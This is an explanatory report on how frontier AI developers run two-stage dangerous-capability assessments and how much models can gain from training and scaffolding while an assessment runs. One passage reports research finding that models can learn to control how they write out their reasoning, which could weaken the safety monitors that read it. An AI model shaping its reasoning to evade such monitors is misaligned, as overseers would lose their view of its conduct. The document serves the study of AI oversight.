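# Capability growth between an AI warning trigger and its confirmatory assessment

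## Two-stage capability testing and the interval it creates

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. They often do this in two stages. The first is a quick and fairly cheap check that is meant to flag every version of a model that might be dangerous, and developers accept that it will also flag some harmless ones. When the check flags a version, the developer starts a slower and more expensive study to find out whether the model has the capability.

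The quick check is a *trigger*, and the slower study is a *confirmatory assessment*. A trigger can be a test score, an amount of computing power or a date. The *assessment interval* is the time from when the trigger is reached to when the developer makes a decision based on the confirmatory result. It can last weeks, and the developer may keep improving the model throughout, so the result may describe an outdated version.

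### Why developers test twice

A full study of every version of a model would be impractical. The slower tests can include laboratory work with biological materials, long sessions with outside experts and studies by independent evaluators, while a developer may produce new versions every few weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this as a reason for the two-stage design. The company was releasing better models more often than before, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to check that those tests were sound.

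Suppose that 5 of 100 model versions have a dangerous ability. A cheap first check that catches all 5 might also flag 19 of the 95 harmless ones, leaving the developer with 24 versions to study closely instead of 100. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous version is far worse than studying a harmless one, but not if the check misses even one of the 5, because an unflagged version usually gets no closer look. The first check therefore needs high sensitivity, meaning few misses. The confirmatory assessment also has to clear the 19 harmless versions without clearing any of the dangerous ones, which is harder and explains most of its cost.

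### How a model gains capability

Developers build a large model in steps. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. This produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Post-training* then adjusts those weights through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces successful attempts.

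A model can also become more useful or more dangerous without any change to its weights if its *scaffolding* improves. Scaffolding is the software around the model, including tools, memory, prompts, and set-ups in which several copies work together. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look weak, so a low score is weak evidence of low ability unless the elicitation was thorough.

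Because better algorithms can substitute for extra hardware, some developers track *effective compute*. If a new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older model would have with K times its training compute, effective compute has risen by a factor of K. For example, doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute by a factor of four.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing a trigger, by contrast, requires the developer to assess the model more closely.

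### Three company frameworks and their versions

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published procedures of this general kind. The companies revise them often, so it matters which version a description is based on.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective May 14, 2025, sets out the two stages most explicitly, but it is no longer in force. A comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, dates from July 8, 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than those it has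 already analyzed in public. Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Version 2.2 is still worth studying because it set numbers for steps that other frameworks leave to judgment.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. Its main capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level of ability.

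Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, is the latest published version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal compliance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite had begun. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds, placing a new model, Astra, at the highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, adds early guidelines for making structured safety arguments before training runs continue. The company was still working on a framework to codify those practices.

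### What sets off a closer look

Under version 2.2, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, which asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant areas had risen by the equivalent of four times or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

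Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so the six-month condition covered gains that effective compute might miss. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

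Both conditions measure change since an earlier model rather than how close the new model is to a capability threshold, so the design depends on the earlier assessment having found a large enough margin below the threshold. For AI research ability, Anthropic added a different kind of check, under which it would start testing for the full threshold once a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

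OpenAI's first stage measures the level of ability more directly. Before deployment, every model within the framework's scope undergoes "scalable evaluations", automated tests used as proxies for dangerous abilities that would be slow or risky to test in full. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, may recommend that OpenAI take no further action.

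Google combines the two approaches. It runs a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks whether capability has changed materially, using general benchmarks and features such as the model's size and origin. Staff run this check on various checkpoints, or saved copies, after a post-training run. If the change is large enough to undermine the earlier case for the model's safety, the later version also needs a critical capability assessment.

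That assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which test for particular threats. Google sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level and may base it on expert judgment as well as scores. The alert should come while the model is still below the critical level, early enough that the model will not pass that level unnoticed before the next assessment. Google's process therefore has three layers: a light check for change, a substantial set of tests, and a closer analysis if those tests reach the alert threshold. How much warning this margin gives depends on the speed of progress.

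### What the closer look involves

Anthropic's comprehensive assessment put the burden of proof on safety. Staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. That required four things:

1. **Threat models.** A convincing account of who might cause harm with the model and how, with no substantial risk left out.
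2. **Evaluations.** Tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, along with checks that a low score reflected the model and was no accident of test design.
3. **Elicitation.** Attempts to get dangerous results with the resources of a realistic attacker, on versions of the model without safety training that might hide its abilities.
4. **Forecasting.** Informal estimates of how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

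Anthropic hoped to finish the testing and reach a decision within about a month. The findings went into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to make the decision. If staff could not make the required case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would upgrade its safeguards while testing whether the model also came too close to the next threshold up. Failing the assessment therefore did not prove that a model was dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

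At OpenAI the slower stage is optional. The Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report on the automated results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve experts trying to get the model to do harmful work, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Since the group weighs all the available evidence, it can recommend a threshold's safeguards based on automated results alone, which may make the interval very short. The recommendation then depends more on how well the automated tests reflect the real danger.

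Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and analyzes the risk, with outside experts where needed. Google then prepares a response plan, which usually centers on safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable, Google may instead move the alert threshold.

The slower stage is meant to be confirmatory, but its results can also be wrong or uncertain. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence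 was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

### Five dates

Any two-stage assessment has five important dates. The developer learns or does something different on each, and the model or its surroundings can change between one date and the next.

| Date | What happens | What can change before the next date |
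|---|---|---|
| Snapshot taken | The developer saves the exact version that testers will study, with its tools and settings | Training continues on newer versions while the quick check runs |
| Trigger crossed | A score, an amount of compute or a date reaches the level that calls for a fuller study | Post-training adds skills, engineers improve the scaffolding, testers find better elicitation methods, staff start using newer versions |
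| Result ready | The confirmatory assessment produces its finding about the snapshot | Another version finishes training, or release plans change, for example to let customers fine-tune the model |
| Decision made | The people in charge decide whether to treat the model as over the capability threshold | Use of the model spreads, attackers learn new methods, further training brings the next threshold closer |
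| Safeguards working | The developer has put the required protections in place and tested them | Both the model and the methods of attack keep developing |

In another invented case, a developer saves a snapshot on March 1, and an automated test crosses its trigger on March 8. The confirmatory result is ready on April 12, managers decide on April 19, and the safeguards are working by May 10. The assessment interval is six weeks, from March 8 to April 19, but the snapshot is seven weeks old when managers decide, and the safeguards aren't working until nine weeks after the first warning. A promise to finish testing within a month of the trigger would limit only the time between the trigger and the confirmatory result.

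Testers may take a new snapshot after the trigger. This makes the evidence more recent when the decision is made, but it comes from a different version of the model than the one that activated the trigger. A calendar trigger, like Anthropic's six months, needs no snapshot. With a score-based trigger, the model may have passed the threshold some time before anyone ran the check, so developers who test rarely will record the crossing late.

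Safeguards can also come before the decision. OpenAI commits to starting work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and many protections carry over from earlier models. Safeguards also do not always take effect on a single date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately, with sandboxed environments for research and close monitoring of behavior for internal deployment. A model that OpenAI's staff use every day may need working protections long before its public release.

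### Three questions to keep apart

Tests can show whether the alarm was right about the snapshot, within the limits of elicitation. The snapshot is one fixed version with known tools and settings, so the answer does not depend on what the developer has done since. Later testers may still overturn the answer if better elicitation reveals an ability in the same weights that earlier testers missed.

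The snapshot's test results alone cannot show whether the alarm is right about today's model. Someone also has to compare the current version with the snapshot and judge whether the differences matter. A positive finding usually stays valid longer than a negative one. If the snapshot could already carry out a dangerous task, a later version with more training and better tools probably can too, and someone could still steal or misuse the snapshot itself. If the snapshot fell just short, a modest improvement could reverse the finding. Anthropic tried to address this with its forecasting requirement, though it called its forecasts informal and hoped to improve them.

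The developer has to decide how to manage the risk before the confirmatory assessment is finished, while the evidence is still incomplete. Waiting for the result is one such decision, because the developer and its users may keep working with the model in the meantime. Other options include temporary safeguards, a limit on further training or a pause.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had cyber capabilities at the Critical level. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. On September 1, after additional evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. During the 25 days between the warning and this conclusion, OpenAI had to decide how to handle the model without a confirmed finding.

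## How training and post-training raise capability during the assessment

An assessment interval of about a month gives a developer time to change a model considerably. Staff can continue its pretraining, put it through more reinforcement learning or merge specialized versions into it, and each of these makes its weights differ from those of the tested snapshot. They can also use the model to help build its successor, which doesn't change the snapshot but gives the developer a stronger model to assess sooner. Better scaffolding can raise capability further without any training.

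### What changes, and which tests to repeat

A developer that saves a snapshot partway through pretraining will usually continue the run. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, so a one-month assessment could span a quarter to a third of a run. More pretraining tends to improve a model at almost every task, because the training text covers almost every subject. A mid-run snapshot can also look weaker than its share of the run's computing power would suggest, because developers usually shrink the weight updates toward the end of a run, which brings a late improvement.

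Before staff can test the new weights, they have to repeat the post-training that made the snapshot usable, because a raw pretrained model only continues text. Then they need to rerun the automated tests in every risk area and, if the scores have changed much, repeat the expert sessions and laboratory studies. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, can help them decide whether this is worth doing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

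Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which can change a model more than months of pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 126 to 153 in that time. A trigger based only on pretraining, without a backstop like Anthropic's six-month condition, would have missed most of that rise.

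After a model has had more reinforcement learning, testers should start with cybersecurity and AI research. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can easily check the result, such as whether code runs or whether a model has broken into a practice system. Testers should also let the new version work for longer on each task, since it may make better use of the time. Laboratory studies in biology can wait if scores on the automated biology questions have not changed.

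One team may fine-tune a copy of the model for coding while another fine-tunes a copy for medicine, and staff may later combine the results by averaging weights or by adding each team's data to the next post-training run. Testers would repeat the tests in the areas the teams worked on, and they should also sample other areas, because the effects of fine-tuning can spread. In an April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe training four models on a small set of examples of following instructions about how to write out reasoning. On tasks unlike those examples, the models' average rate of following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The rate is still low, but some safety monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that can control how it writes its reasoning may be harder to monitor. A merge unrelated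 to weapons or hacking could therefore require staff to retest their monitors.

When the model helps build its successor, testers need to measure again how much the model speeds up research. The successor also needs its own trigger check and, if it crosses the trigger, its own confirmatory assessment.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of this speed-up. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A developer's overall progress may speed up by less, because the pilot covered a single, well-defined task and real development also has to wait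 for computing power and long experiments.

### How fast capability has been rising

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch drew a straight line through the 13 models that set a new record on release between then and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models. That is about 1.2 points in one month and 3.5 points in three months. The three-month gain is roughly a sixth of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

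Progress has recently run ahead of that line. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Epoch's line, extended to that week, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.5 to 174. The record is therefore at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. The comparison is approximate because Epoch fitted the line to an edition of the index from September 1.

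METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's older estimate was that this horizon doubled every seven months, but in early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for more recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of METR's November update, gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot and adds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on a wider set of tasks. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows by 19% in one month and 68% in three. A model that could manage four-hour tasks at the time of the trigger would be followed three months later by one that could manage tasks of nearly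 seven hours.

The largest change is in pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is a form of pretraining loss, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Three months at the new rate brings as much improvement as 21 months at the old one.

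| Measure | Recent rate | Expected change in one month | Expected change in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, record-setting models | 14 points a year | 1.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Anthropic's own version of the index, Anthropic models | About 29 points a year | 2.4 points | 7.3 points |
| METR 50% time horizon | Doubles every four months | 19% longer | 68% longer |
| OpenAI log-perplexity | Falls 0.156 a year | Falls 0.013 | Falls 0.039 |

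The row for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and examined its internal data. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The slope of 29 points a year is from the discussion of METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

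An assessment concerns one developer's model, so that developer's own rate of capability growth is a better guide than the industry average, if anyone can measure it. For Anthropic in late 2026, using the industry average would have understated the expected change by about half.

None of these measures can reliably detect a month's growth. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of average progress. Some of that error may cancel out when two versions take the same tests, but a general index is still too coarse to show that a model's capability has not changed over a few weeks.

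ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of growth at the current pace. Such a shift would have little effect on a forecast of how much a model will improve, but it could greatly change when a model appears to reach a trigger set at a fixed task length, such as Anthropic's check for software tasks of two to eight hours.

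It is also unclear how an improvement in loss translates into ability. If a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining led directly to more capable models, the broad capability indexes should have broken trend as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they have not, and that METR researchers suggest a possible reason, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the text they write while working on a problem. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the company changed how its models split up text partway through the series. A developer would be unwise to multiply its estimates of dangerous capability by seven. It would also be unwise to treat the break in the loss trend as noise, because the extra pretraining strength may show up later, once post-training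 makes use of it.

### Differences between versions of one model

These rates compare different models, often from different companies. For an assessment, it would be more useful to know how much a single model's capability changes after testers take their snapshot. Epoch's data offer a rough substitute, because developers sometimes release an updated version of a model under the same name.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Days between releases | Change in points |
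|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023: 126.2 | June 2023: 121.9 | 91 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024: 127.2 | September 2024: 132.7 | 133 | +5.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024: 128.8 | November 2024: 129.4 | 191 | +0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024: 130.0 | October 2024: 134.3 | 124 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024: 133.1 | March 2025: 137.1 | 88 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025: 144.6 | May 2025: 143.0 | 36 | −1.6 |
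| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025: 143.0 | June 2025: 145.8 | 30 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026: 149.2 | August 2026: 155.2 | 111 | +5.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each gained 4 to 6 points in three to four and a half months. The industry's frontier, at 14 points a year, gains about as much in the same time. An update that a company presents as a revision of an existing model can therefore raise capability as much as new models do.

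The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two 90% intervals overlap for every model in the table except DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies also tend to release the updates that turn out well, which biases the average gain upward, and two versions with the same name may not share a pretrained base. The falls for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may only be measurement error, but they show that a later version can score lower, so testers who see no rise between two checkpoints should not take this as proof that nothing has improved.

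DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 133.1 for the first version of V3, and DeepSeek released the two models 25 days apart. The 6.6-point gain equals almost six months of average progress at the frontier. We can't infer from the release dates how long the training took, but the case shows how much a developer can add to a fixed base in post-training.

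In the other case, METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. dprkay takes this to mean that each pair consists of different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The gaps within the pairs are 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. If this interpretation is right, the difference between checkpoints is close to what the average rate would predict for a short assessment. However, it is an outsider's inference from a redacted chart and covers only two pairs.

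These scores all measure general ability. To track a dangerous skill in the same way, testers would have to give every checkpoint the same tasks, tools and amount of elicitation. If the last checkpoint gets more careful prompting than the first, the change in scores will reflect both the model's improvement and the better prompting.

### Whether the growth is smooth

Growth averaged 1.2 points a month, but the record-setting models behind Epoch's line came at irregular intervals and raised the record by uneven amounts. After OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, no model set a new record for 104 days, and then two did within 16 days of each other. The steps from one record to the next ranged from 0.3 points to 6.0, and the largest, from o1-mini to o1, equaled five months of average growth. The November 2026 record was 5 points above the previous one.

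Release dates somewhat exaggerate this unevenness, because a model may improve steadily for months inside a company before the public sees any of it. But developers also see somewhat uneven progress. A post-trained model is built on a pretrained base, and when the developer switches to a new base, the improvements its researchers have accumulated since the last one can take effect at once.

gw explains the break in OpenAI's loss data in this way. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account the sudden steepening is the release of a backlog, and the rate should fall again once OpenAI has used it up. Cotra and Denain's two straight lines fit the data, but so would a large step followed by a more ordinary slope, and a handful of models since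 February is too few to tell the two apart. For an assessment the difference is important. A steady rate makes every month about equally risky, whereas a backlog concentrates the risk in the weeks when the developer switches to the new base.

Industry-wide averages also hide jumps at individual companies. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated Epoch's data by developer and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry-wide trend shows a single acceleration because OpenAI led the field in the first period and Anthropic caught up in the second. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because of the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, METR may have attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. Whatever the cause, anyone who extrapolated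 from Anthropic's past progress in late 2025 would have expected about half of the improvement that followed.

dprkay suggests that indexes of this kind may be biased toward producing straight lines, because researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. dprkay also finds that a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before, matches METR's data quite well. METR's own analysis is evidence against a jump without faster growth. Both together remain possible, and that would be the most difficult case for a developer that has set its triggers by extrapolation.

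### Why an average can mislead about one dangerous skill

Even if general progress were perfectly smooth, not every skill would improve smoothly or at the same speed. Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of four measures of progress, an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

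The unevenness is greatest between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgment. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds. When models had to design new evaluations for METR, its employees considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports, although coding ability was still growing exponentially. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

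Naam (2026) takes this argument further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a high score can run a long, messy project, but it is less reassuring about the narrower skills that many capability thresholds describe. For example, breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, and an attacker who can retry many times does not need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

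A dangerous task can also require many steps in a row, so gradual improvement at each step can rapidly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, the model must get every one right, and it fails at each step with the same probability. On these assumptions, the model's time horizon doubles when its error rate per step halves. If the error rate starts at 3% and halves every four months, in line with METR's trend, the chance of completing the attack rises from 5% to 8% after one month, 17% after three months and 47% after eight. Real attacks differ, since a model may recover from a mistake or get stuck at one especially hard step, but reliability does seem to work like this in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described the models of November 2025 as only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet good enough to cross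 "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a post-training researcher at OpenAI, also starts with reliability in explaining why progress feels sudden.

A missing ability can produce an even sharper change. If an attack needs five abilities and the model has four, it will fail every time, and its score will stay at zero however much those four improve. Merging one fine-tune that supplies the fifth could then raise the score to a dangerous level within days. A test that records only complete successes gives no warning of this. Testers can get some warning by scoring each stage separately and by giving the model the solution to a stage where it is stuck, to see whether it can finish the rest. When the model is only one ability short of the threshold, testers need to check for that ability after every merge,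 and an average rate of progress is of little use in deciding how long the old result will hold.

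## How scaffolding raises capability after the weights are fixed

A developer could stop all training on the day a model crosses a trigger and still have a more capable system when the confirmatory result arrives. Engineers can keep improving the scaffolding or let the model use more computation on each task, neither of which changes the weights from the tested snapshot.

### One task with and without scaffolding

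Suppose testers give a model a common hacking exercise. They hide a short string of characters, called a flag, on a practice server with a security flaw. The model passes if it reports the flag.

Without scaffolding, the model receives a description of the server and writes one reply. It may name the right flaw and write commands that would exploit it, but it cannot run them to get the flag, so the testers record a failure.

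With a simple scaffold, the same model can work through the exercise:

1. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a command. The program runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output.
3. The first attack fails, and the error message shows that the server runs a different version of the software than the model assumed. The model changes the attack and tries again.
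4. After many rounds, the record of the work is almost too long for the model to take in at once. The program has the model write a summary, which replaces the earlier rounds.
5. The model finds a string and submits it. If the string is wrong, the model can keep trying until its budget runs out.

Researchers call this loop of acting and reading the result ReAct. Other scaffolds add more structure. In Triframe, which METR developed for its own tests, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated one, as METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains.

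In this example, the model's weights already contained the knowledge needed to carry out the attack. The scaffold supplied facts about this server and a chance to recover from the mistake. Both results accurately describe the same weights, but only the second would worry a developer.

### Gains measured as training compute

Scaffolds help with different tasks, so it is hard to compare a ten-point gain in mathematics with a ten-point gain in coding. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

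1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its performance again with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers worked from published results and ran no experiments. Often they could find only a minimum for the gain from an enhancement, by looking for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. For example, GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold called LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a coding test. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance on the test by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

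| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
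| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Some, like Toolformer, need a little fine-tuning, but step-by-step prompts and LATS work on frozen weights. A single good enhancement can therefore raise capability more than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's version 2.2 trigger, at least on the tasks it helps with.

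These numbers overstate the general effect. Toolformer had access to a translation system and still showed no significant improvement in translation. Davidson and colleagues note that inventors may choose tests that favor their methods, and they suspect that the gains shrink when several enhancements serve the same task. For many agents, the gain also cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute. A model without tools, for example, cannot browse the web however much it is trained.

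Gundlach, Brown and colleagues later compared scaffolds by cost, using a public leaderboard of 18 models on agent tasks. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price, which they equate to roughly two years of model progress. Differences between scaffolds also explained more of the variation in their data than differences between models did. However, most of their comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as a baseline, and the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

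### The same model with a different scaffold

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds with five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

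On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Opus, the most capable Claude model in the study, gained the most on the harder tasks once the faulty runs were excluded, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The ReAct loop had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap.

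Starace cites an older result of similar size from Pimpale and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

METR found almost no difference between its own simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. METR points out that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone.

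These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from fixing something that the first scaffold lacked. Once a scaffold has the right tools and handles long tasks properly, replacing it with another good one may not change the average much, but it can still change which tasks the model solves. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) with each of two scaffolds on a test of reproducing scientific results, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model solved 38 tasks with at least one of the scaffolds, so testers who used only one would have missed six tasks that it could do.

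Some of those differences are probably due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning a different model under identical settings moved that model's score by 0.133. Testers need repeated runs before they can credit a new scaffold with a small gain.

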